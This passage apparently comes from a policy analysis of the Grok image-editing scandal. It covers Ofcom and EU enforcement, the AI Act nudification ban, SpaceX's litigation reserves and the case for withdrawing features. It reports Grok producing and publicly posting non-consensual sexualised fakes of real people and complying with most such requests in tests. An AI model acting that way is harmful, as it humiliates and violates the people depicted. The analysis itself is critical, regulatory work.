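Griffiths also reported that Ofcom had issued 31 fines under the act, worth over £7 million, but that companies had paid £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most of the fines went to small foreign services. He expects large companies to pay more reliably because they usually have assets in Britain that Ofcom can pursue.

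British law also had a gap in its coverage of the standalone Grok service, where outside tests had found some of the most explicit pictures. The Online Safety Act mainly covers material that users share with one another or find through a search, and Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the standalone service's creation of illegal images. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened a separate investigation covering both X and xAI.

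Eleven months after it began, Ofcom's investigation into X has produced no finding on whether the company broke the law. Ofcom had found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes see pornography on X. X fixed this immediately, and in October Ofcom put that part of the case aside without a finding so that it could concentrate on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). This is a sensible use of a regulator's time, and children benefit from a quick fix, but it also shows companies that a prompt patch can end part of an investigation.

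The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which was still open in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X had filed three annual risk reports under the law without assessing Grok in any of them. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the Commission should stop platforms from choosing which of their services to assess, and doubts that new rules will help if the Commission doesn't enforce the ones it has.

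### The new European ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic pictures of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

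Companies can't put an AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against nudification, such as ways to detect abuse (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). In effect, the ban requires general image editors to have guardrails before release. A company whose safeguards are inadequate has to improve them or leave the market.

The possible fine is large even for Grok's owner, SpaceX, which had revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). The maximum fine of 7% would be about $1.3 billion if regulators counted all of that revenue. That is more than the $818 million that the unit containing X and xAI took in during the first quarter of 2026. But the likely fine is what matters to the company, and nobody can estimate it before the first cases.

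The ban's wording may also not cover many of the pictures that caused the scandal. A fake picture of a colleague in a bikini humiliates her, but it doesn't obviously show her intimate parts or a sexually explicit activity. So a company could comply with the ban and still allow some of the pictures that Reuters obtained in January.

The ban also applies in principle to Grok's rivals, which should make it cheaper for any one company to remove the feature. But the day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites, which use AI to undress people in photographs, were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but as long as the sites stay up, users who lose the feature on one service can find it on another.

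### What SpaceX has set aside for legal claims

SpaceX's accounts give a rough idea of the legal costs. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that the company had set aside $530 million for potential litigation losses as of December 2025, and that some of this could relate to Grok's sexualised pictures. SpaceX put the figure at $354 million in its first quarterly filing in August 2026, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026).

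SpaceX's $530 million in probable litigation losses may not all come from the Grok scandal. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, lists privacy cases, patent disputes and content moderation among SpaceX's legal troubles, as well as Grok's deepfakes. Some reports nonetheless attribute the whole sum to Grok, such as Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which puts Grok's legal risk at more than €460 million, roughly the same amount. The fall from $530 million to $354 million doesn't show that the Grok claims have shrunk, since SpaceX may have paid or settled other claims.

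Even a separate figure for Grok would not show what it costs to keep the image editor running. It would include claims over past pictures, which SpaceX would face even if it withdrew the editor. It would also leave out many future risks because, like the August figure, it would cover only losses that are "probable and reasonably estimable". In the invented example, the company had a 20% chance of paying $200 million. That loss isn't probable, so the company would set aside nothing for it, but it should still count the risk as a $40 million cost when deciding what to do.

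The $354 million for all of SpaceX's disputes is less than half of what X and xAI took in during one quarter. The share of that revenue that depends on the image editor is unknown.

Appearing to admit fault may have worried SpaceX more. It published the prospectus for its share sale in May 2026, while the Canadian case was still open, and Axios noted that the sale relied heavily on expectations of future growth. A worldwide suspension of Grok Imagine would have been awkward to explain to investors then.

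### The case for leaving a feature on

Withdrawing a feature also takes it away from people who use it harmlessly, which matters more when harmless use is a larger share of the total. At the height of the Grok scandal, by one estimate, about two-thirds of the pictures were sexualised, so a suspension would have stopped about one other picture for every two sexualised ones. By mid-January, fewer than a tenth of the public account's pictures showed people in minimal attire, so a suspension would have stopped at least nine other pictures for each of those. The case for suspending the account was therefore strongest before xAI had patched anything, which is also when a company knows least about the problem.

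Users who lose a feature may also move to a product with weaker safeguards. Nudification sites are examples of such products, but their existence doesn't establish how many people would switch to them. There are also no reliable figures on where users went after OpenAI retired GPT-4o or Character.AI ended open chat for teenagers.

Withdrawing a feature can backfire if enough users move to a less careful rival. Grok complied with 67% of Reuters' requests in late January. Suppose a nudification site fulfils every request, and people make as many requests there as they did on Grok. Withdrawing Grok's image editor would then reduce the number of abusive pictures unless at least 67% of the people requesting them moved to the site. If Grok's filters had let through only 1% of requests, withdrawal would increase the number of abusive pictures if more than 1% moved. This risk is therefore a good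 reason to keep a product with strong guardrails, but a poor reason to keep one whose guardrails often fail.

The calculation also counts every picture as equally harmful, although a fake on an obscure website is less likely to reach people who know the victim than one @Grok posted under her own photograph.

Companies also learn from real use, as Collingridge's dilemma suggests, and withdrawing a feature cuts off new requests. But the company keeps the requests it has recorded, which in Grok's case produced millions of pictures in under a fortnight. It can also pay outsiders to attack the rebuilt feature, or reopen it to a small group first. The company learns from real use only if it examines what happens. Whatever the companies learned came through harm to the people in the pictures, who had never agreed to take part.

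Withdrawing only part of a feature can avoid some of these costs. When Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, it left the rest of the image generator running. xAI could have stopped @Grok from editing photographs in public threads and let users keep editing pictures in the app. Most harmless editing would have continued, and xAI would still have seen what people asked for. Somebody could still have made a fake nude of a colleague in private, but Grok would no longer have posted it where her followers could see it.
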